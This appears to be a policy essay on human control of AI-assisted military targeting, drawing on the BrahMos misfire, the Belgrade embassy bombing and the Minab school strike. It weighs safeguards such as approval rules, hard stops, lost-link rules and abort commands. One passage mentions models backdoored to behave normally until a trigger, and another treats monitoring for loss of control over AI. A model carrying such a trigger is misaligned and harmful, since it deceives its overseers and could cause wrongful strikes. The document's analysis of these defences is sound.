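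For India's accidental BrahMos launch to occur, someone would have had to bypass the missile's mechanical and software locks and enter launch codes, according to Indian defence sources cited in the Federation of American Scientists' analysis *Flying Under The Radar*. Even so, the crew left the combat connectors attached, and the air force's inquiry found that the combat team had ignored warnings. The finding about the warnings comes from *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, a Pakistani opinion article in The Express Tribune that is hostile to India but relays India's own findings. Designing the system without such a connection is safer than relying on someone to unplug it before every journey.

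### Unarmed craft and where they fly

An unarmed surveillance drone cannot itself strike a target by mistake. A flight limit can keep the drone 40 kilometres off the coast, for instance, or away from bases with nuclear weapons. Keeping the drone unarmed and limiting where it flies both make it less likely that a rival will mistake it for an attacker, or that its owner will lose it and want to retaliate.

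A radar operator can't see whether a drone carries missiles, though, and the MQ-9 flies both with and without them. A type that never carries weapons would be more reassuring, but Iran shot down one such drone, a Global Hawk, at a point the United States put about 12 kilometres outside Iranian waters. A useful limit on how close drones may fly has to keep them far enough from the boundary that nobody can honestly dispute which side they were on.

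Cameras capture less detail from farther away. With the same camera, a vehicle that covers 40 by 12 pixels from 20 kilometres away covers only 20 by 6 from 40 kilometres, and a crane becomes easier to mistake for a launcher. A rule that keeps drones farther away to calm the rival can therefore make a false report more likely. The rival might also hide ordinary launchers in an area that drones avoid. That risk seems acceptable around nuclear bases, because a sensible government would rarely want to strike a launcher parked there. It is a stronger reason to keep the required distance short along an ordinary coast. Satellites can make up some of the lost detail, but most pass overhead only at intervals.

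### Approval by someone who can refuse

The lawyer in the launcher case established that the strike was lawful, but nobody was responsible for asking whether it was wise. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser answers "should we?" A requirement for higher approval would put the policy question to a minister or national leader whenever the target was an early-warning radar, a command post or a launcher that might carry nuclear warheads.

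Requiring higher approval for certain targets addresses advice that ignores strategic effect more directly than any other requirement does. Higher approval would also interrupt a runaway exchange before it reached those targets, and it gives a leader the chance to call off a reprisal for a lost craft, as Trump did in 2019.

Referring a target to a minister does little against a false report. Before the Belgrade bombing, three meetings at the CIA reviewed the proposed target, and nobody at them asked how the officer had located the building, according to the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), George Tenet's testimony to Congress. The file carried no caution about the location, so reviewers at European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was right. A minister can't weigh a doubt that the staff have left out. The target file should therefore include the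 analyst's uncertainty, and the duty to refer a target upwards should depend on the type of vehicle, since nobody knows which warhead it carries.

The main drawback is the time this takes from a leader. Fifty such targets a day at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours, so the category has to stay small. Governments can also lower the required level of approval when it gets in their way. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports that more than a dozen current and former national security personnel described the Trump administration doing this for lethal force. An internal rule can't prevent such a change, but legislators could at least require notice of it, as Congress now does for waivers of the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons.

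Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that one named person should answer for each AI-assisted strike, which would give that officer a reason to ask for another photograph. After the Minab strike, blame was easy to pass on. Palantir's spokesperson said that even finding flaws in the data was not the company's responsibility, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting.

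There is little evidence that naming a responsible person prevents errors. India announced on 23 August, more than five months after the missile came down, that it held three officers responsible for the BrahMos launch (Kadidal, 2022). Those officers presumably already knew that they would be held responsible for an accidental launch.

*Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on people who oversee AI systems, describes how restricting an overseer's choices can improve safety but may undermine the moral responsibility that was a reason for having a person there. A commander whose software allows only one option should not carry all the blame for taking it, and neither should an analyst who has only a few minutes for each file. It makes sense to name the commander who sets the pace of the work and can stop it as the person responsible.

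### Sources that do not share a mistake

In 1999 the reviewers of the Belgrade target checked the coordinates on the target sheet against what an imagery analyst had put into the database. The CIA statement calls this a "circular process" exposed to "a single point of data base failure". Nobody consulted the American officials who had served in Belgrade and knew that the embassy had moved, or the 1997 intelligence report that gave its new address. At Minab, commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, 凤凰网 reports.

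A force could require at least one confirmation from outside central decision support before anyone approves a strike. It might come from a diplomat, a commercial map or a new picture that an analyst labels without seeing the old label. This is probably the best protection against a false report. In the earlier calculation, an additional reviewer helped far more when the two reviewers' errors were independent. An outside source may also show that a garrison has a nuclear role. After a craft is lost, it can help establish who fired. American officials got this wrong at first when one of their own aircraft brought down an F-16 this December.

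Independent checking becomes harder as the central system grows. More than 100,000 people use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and people who rely on the same picture of a situation cannot check it for each other.

Requiring confirmation from an outside source means missing some real targets. If the source can confirm only four in five real launchers before they move, the force lets the fifth go. Sources that look separate may also be related. For example, a map company may have copied a government list, or two agencies may have bought the same satellite image. Software is well suited to recording where each fact came from, and such a record would expose most of these overlaps.

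### A date that blocks approval

Hospital software uses two kinds of alert, which *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* calls soft stops and hard stops. A soft stop usually shows a warning that the user only has to acknowledge. A hard stop blocks a dangerous order, sometimes until the user takes a significant step such as consulting a pharmacist.

The warnings before the Minab strike were soft stops, which commanders could and did bypass. They appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform, but analysts could not update every entry in time, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN. A hard stop would have blocked approval of any entry older than, say, 90 days unless someone attached new evidence.

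Doctors behave similarly. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Even so, *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* links drug alerts to a 22 per cent fall in prescribing errors. But if commanders overrode warnings even at the clinicians' lowest override rate, about half of the stale targets would get through.

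Blocking an action can cause harm too. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* also mentions a near hard stop that led to clinically important delays in treatment. In a strike force, the equivalent would be a real launcher firing or escaping while staff update its file.

Delaying a strike on a fixed building usually does little military harm. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators objected to the reported haste because the administration had spent weeks planning the war. According to O'Connor, the head of Central Command was reportedly telling Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. A campaign that ran short of targets within five months could probably have waited a few days before striking the oldest entries on its list. The need for surprise is a stronger reason to strike air defences immediately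 than to strike a supposed naval building immediately.

Users will try to get round a block. An officer might attach any recent photograph to reset the date on a stale entry. Somebody outside the commander's staff should therefore release the target, much as a pharmacist releases medication. The age limits should also vary by type of target, because a building's use may change within months, while a runway's stays the same for decades.

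The history of these databases also supports a block. Tenet told Congress in 1999 that agencies often cut database work first when resources are tight, and that they had set up faster procedures for critical updates. The following year he called the embassy bombing "a painful wake-up call", according to FAS's *May 2000 News* (2000). Nineteen years later, the analyst's note about the school at Minab went into the wrong tool. With a block, neglected upkeep would immediately inconvenience the commanders who want the targets, and they have more influence over budgets than analysts do.

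An age limit on target data catches only errors in old entries, such as one for a garrison that has received nuclear-capable missiles since its last review. It would miss a crane that software mislabelled this morning, because the label is new.

### Enough people to review the targets

All of this checking takes labour. Suppose a force wants to strike 1,000 targets a day, roughly the pace of the Iran war's first day, and a proper review takes 30 minutes. The review time and the other inputs below are assumptions.

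people on duty = targets per day × minutes per target / 1,440

The reviews need 500 reviewer-hours a day, or 21 people on duty at all times. With eight-hour shifts, that means 63 people, not counting cover for days off. With only 10 people on duty, the force can either give each target about 14 minutes or require 30 minutes and approve only 480 targets a day.

| Assumed workload | Reviewer-hours | People on duty |
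|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets, one review of 30 minutes | 500 | 21 |
| The same targets, two independent reviews each | 1,000 | 42 |
| 50 strategic targets at 2 hours, 950 others at 30 minutes | 575 | 24 |
| 500 targets that all arrive within six hours | 250 | 42 during the rush |

Taking extra care over the few strategic targets requires only three more people on duty. Handling a rush of targets requires many more, and wars tend to begin with such a rush.

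*Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. The team's specialists did not have to approve every target, but if one person had reviewed a thousand targets in a 12-hour shift, they would have had 43 seconds for each, about twice the time Israeli officers described in Gaza.

A rule that a person must review every target therefore does little unless the number of reviewers limits the number of targets. The DSS could stop accepting nominations when the queue reached a set length. Commanders will object that an enemy without such a limit would strike faster. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. He is probably right about fixed targets, but in a short war where the targets are mobile launchers, speed may matter more than he allows.

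### Craft that lose contact

Klare and Liang want binding rules under which any autonomous weapon shuts down when it loses radio contact with its controllers. Under such a rule, the submersible in Leys's ceasefire scenario would have stopped hunting. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, so it would lock its weapons and fly home by a preset route. This requirement prevents cut-off craft from striking without a human decision or taking part in a runaway exchange. It also keeps a surveillance drone that has lost contact from straying towards a missile base.

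An enemy who learns of the rule can exploit it. Jamming might send a whole patrol home and blind the force just before an attack, and a predictable route home makes the patrol easier to ambush. Even if no attack is planned, a government that suddenly loses sight of enemy launchers may assume one is coming and strike first.

A rule that treats surveillance and firing separately would remove much of this problem. A craft that loses its link can keep recording and return with its images, or wait in a safe area for a set time while it tries a backup link. Both options require authority to move, but not to fire. Staff also need a standing instruction not to treat lost contact alone as evidence of an attack, because storms, faults and their own side's jamming also cut links.

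The objection is still partly right for armed craft. A state that relied on them to destroy launchers under heavy jamming would have to forgo some strikes it wanted, and no design could prevent that. Near a nuclear-armed rival's forces, that loss seems worth accepting to have weapons that will stop attacking when a ceasefire is ordered. Against an invading tank column, a government might reasonably choose to limit the craft by area and time instead.

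### Stopping a weapon after launch

A command that destroys or diverts a missile in flight gives people a last chance to correct a mistake, whether it began with a false report, bad advice or a technical fault. According to FAS, the BrahMos apparently had no self-destruct mechanism, so nobody could stop it after launch. Such a command only helps if someone learns of the mistake in time. A missile takes 15 minutes to fly 200 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour, and four minutes at 3,000.

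In Belgrade there was time to stop the strike, but the senior managers who might have intervened never heard about the problem. The officer who doubted the target telephoned the task force in Naples three days beforehand. That evening he found more evidence, but he left for a training course without passing it on. When he reached Naples again on the day of the raid, the aircraft was already on its way. His colleagues there said later they had understood him to mean the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters. The crew could presumably have turned back at any point before they released the bombs. An abort requirement should therefore specify who can order an abort, and let any officer who doubts a target reach that person directly.

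An enemy might try to fake the abort signal to disarm incoming missiles, but encrypted single-use codes would make that difficult. Jamming matters less here than it does for a lost-link rule, because a missile that does not receive the abort command flies on as it would have without one. An abort cannot undo the launch, which the rival's radar has already detected.

### Logs and rehearsed crises

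Logs can record what the software displayed, what evidence a reviewer opened and for how long. They help a force find the next bad entry and can support its explanation to a rival, but they don't prevent the strike they describe. Probasco and colleagues suggest that if incident reports became normal, competitors could communicate more clearly when an AI failure looked like aggression. Accurate logs also reveal how a system works, so a government would probably release only extracts.

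*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, argues that monitoring has to measure how good human oversight is, as well as whether it happens. Good first measures would be the typical time reviewers spend on each target and the share of targets they reject. A week without rejections would suggest that reviewers have stopped reading, since the software is unlikely to have become perfect.

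Someone must also be free to reach unwelcome conclusions. In 2025 a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment undermined Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources said leaders did not want a repeat of that after Minab. Inspectors outside the chain of command might be safer, but Allam reports that the administration fired inspectors general too.

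Tests should combine outdated entries, a failed communications link, tired staff, a full queue and an interactive simulation of the rival's system. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's rules for buying software to a hypothetical targeting program. It found no fixed mechanism for verifying, before the program moves from planning to execution, that human oversight is technically possible.

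Passing such a test doesn't prove that a model is safe. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until some trigger appears. That is a reason to keep barriers that don't depend on the model, such as the missing cable. Probasco and colleagues also want commanders to be able to withdraw a decision support system when conditions change, which is realistic only if the staff have practised working without it.

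### When missiles are already in the air

A ship's crew with thirty seconds before a missile hits cannot consult an outside source or a minister, so none of the requirements for approval should apply there. Summers notes that automated air defences already complete engagements without people, but within a narrow range of conditions that people set in advance. People then exercise control by choosing those conditions, testing them and deciding when to switch the system on. In 2003, a Patriot battery whose conditions were too broad shot down a British Tornado. Such systems should also fire automatically only at incoming objects, never at the launcher or radar behind them. An interceptor fired by mistake can still shoot down an airliner, but it is much less likely to hit a rival's nuclear forces.

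A launcher that is about to fire is a harder case, because destroying it on the ground is also a form of defence. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and a quarter of real launchers fire in that time. In the earlier example of a quiet coast, about 8 in 100 alarms were real, so for every 100 alarms the check would let about two launchers fire and could prevent up to 92 mistaken strikes. Near a front line, where 83 in 100 alarms were real, it would let about 21 launchers fire and prevent at most 17 mistaken strikes.

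The argument for waiting is far stronger on these numbers at the start of a crisis than in the middle of a war. But the counts weight every missile and every mistake equally, when one missile might kill hundreds of people and one mistaken strike might lead to nuclear use. A government can ease the choice beforehand with shelters, interceptors and dispersed forces that let it survive the first missile without having to shoot first, though small states may not be able to afford these measures.

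### People make mistakes too

Software might have caught the error that people missed at Minab. Albergotti compares the debate to the one over self-driving cars, which have some horrific accidents but, in his view, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. If he is right about targeting as well, some requirements for human control could lead to more deaths.

Central Command seems to agree in part. After the strike, it worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir on dozens of changes to Maven, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the news site The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. This is a sensible use of software. A human-control requirement should settle who makes the decision, and software may well do more of the checking.

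But operators can ignore a flag unless it blocks approval. Maven also cannot correct the authoritative database on its own, so an error it detects may reappear later through another system.

Better checking can also lead to more strikes, including more on stale targets. Assume that 1 in 100 target entries is stale and that a careful reviewer working alone catches half of the stale ones. Then assume that software catches 90 per cent of them before the review, and that the reviewer becomes less careful and catches only a tenth of the rest. Together they miss 9 per cent of the stale entries instead of 50. But if the software also lets the force review 1,000 entries a day instead of 100, the expected number of stale targets that get through rises from 0.5 to 0.9 a day.

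Albergotti similarly warns that automation could make deadly errors on a large scale. A force would keep more of automation's benefit if it used the saved time to check for errors.

### What a rival may still believe

A government could follow all nine requirements perfectly, and its rival could still mistake surveillance for the start of an attack, especially if the rival's own software mislabelled the drone. The rival's radar operator can see a drone or a missile, but not that a minister approved the mission or that the weapons are locked. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States had a detailed and apparently true explanation, but relations with China still went into a "deep freeze", in the words of the account that FAS published.

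These requirements also cannot prevent a well-informed leader from deciding that the loss of a craft warrants a reprisal, which would be a policy choice, however unwise.

Each side in a runaway exchange controls only its own replies, so human review on one side may not stop the escalation. Suppose one side's software answers every move with one that is 1.5 times as threatening, while human review on the other side limits each reply to 0.6 times the threat of the move it answers. Each pair of replies then multiplies the threat by 0.9, and the exchange dies out. If the software's factor is 2 instead, each pair multiplies the threat by 1.2, and the exchange keeps growing.

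A rival can see or check the remaining options, such as craft of a type that never carries weapons, distances announced in advance, logs after an accident, and existing hotlines and agreements between governments. A suspicious government may still discount them, because an attacker could offer most of them too.

The ratings in the table are judgements. "Strong" means that a requirement would usually stop that route if people followed it, and "some" means that it would make the route less likely or less damaging.

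| Requirement | False report | Watcher taken for attacker | Reprisal for a lost craft | Strategic effect ignored | No human decision | Two automated forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person re-enters the target | – | – | – | – | Strong | Some |
| Unarmed craft with flight limits | Can worsen | Some | Some | – | Some | – |
| Higher approval for strategic targets | – | – | Some | Strong | – | Some |
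| Independent second source | Strong | – | Some | Some | – | – |
| Age limit that blocks approval | Some | – | – | Some | – | – |
| Named person responsible | Some | – | – | Some | – | – |
| Stop or return on a lost link | – | Some | – | – | Strong | Some |
| Abort after launch | Some | – | – | Some | Some | – |
| Logs and crisis tests | Some | – | – | Some | Some | Some |
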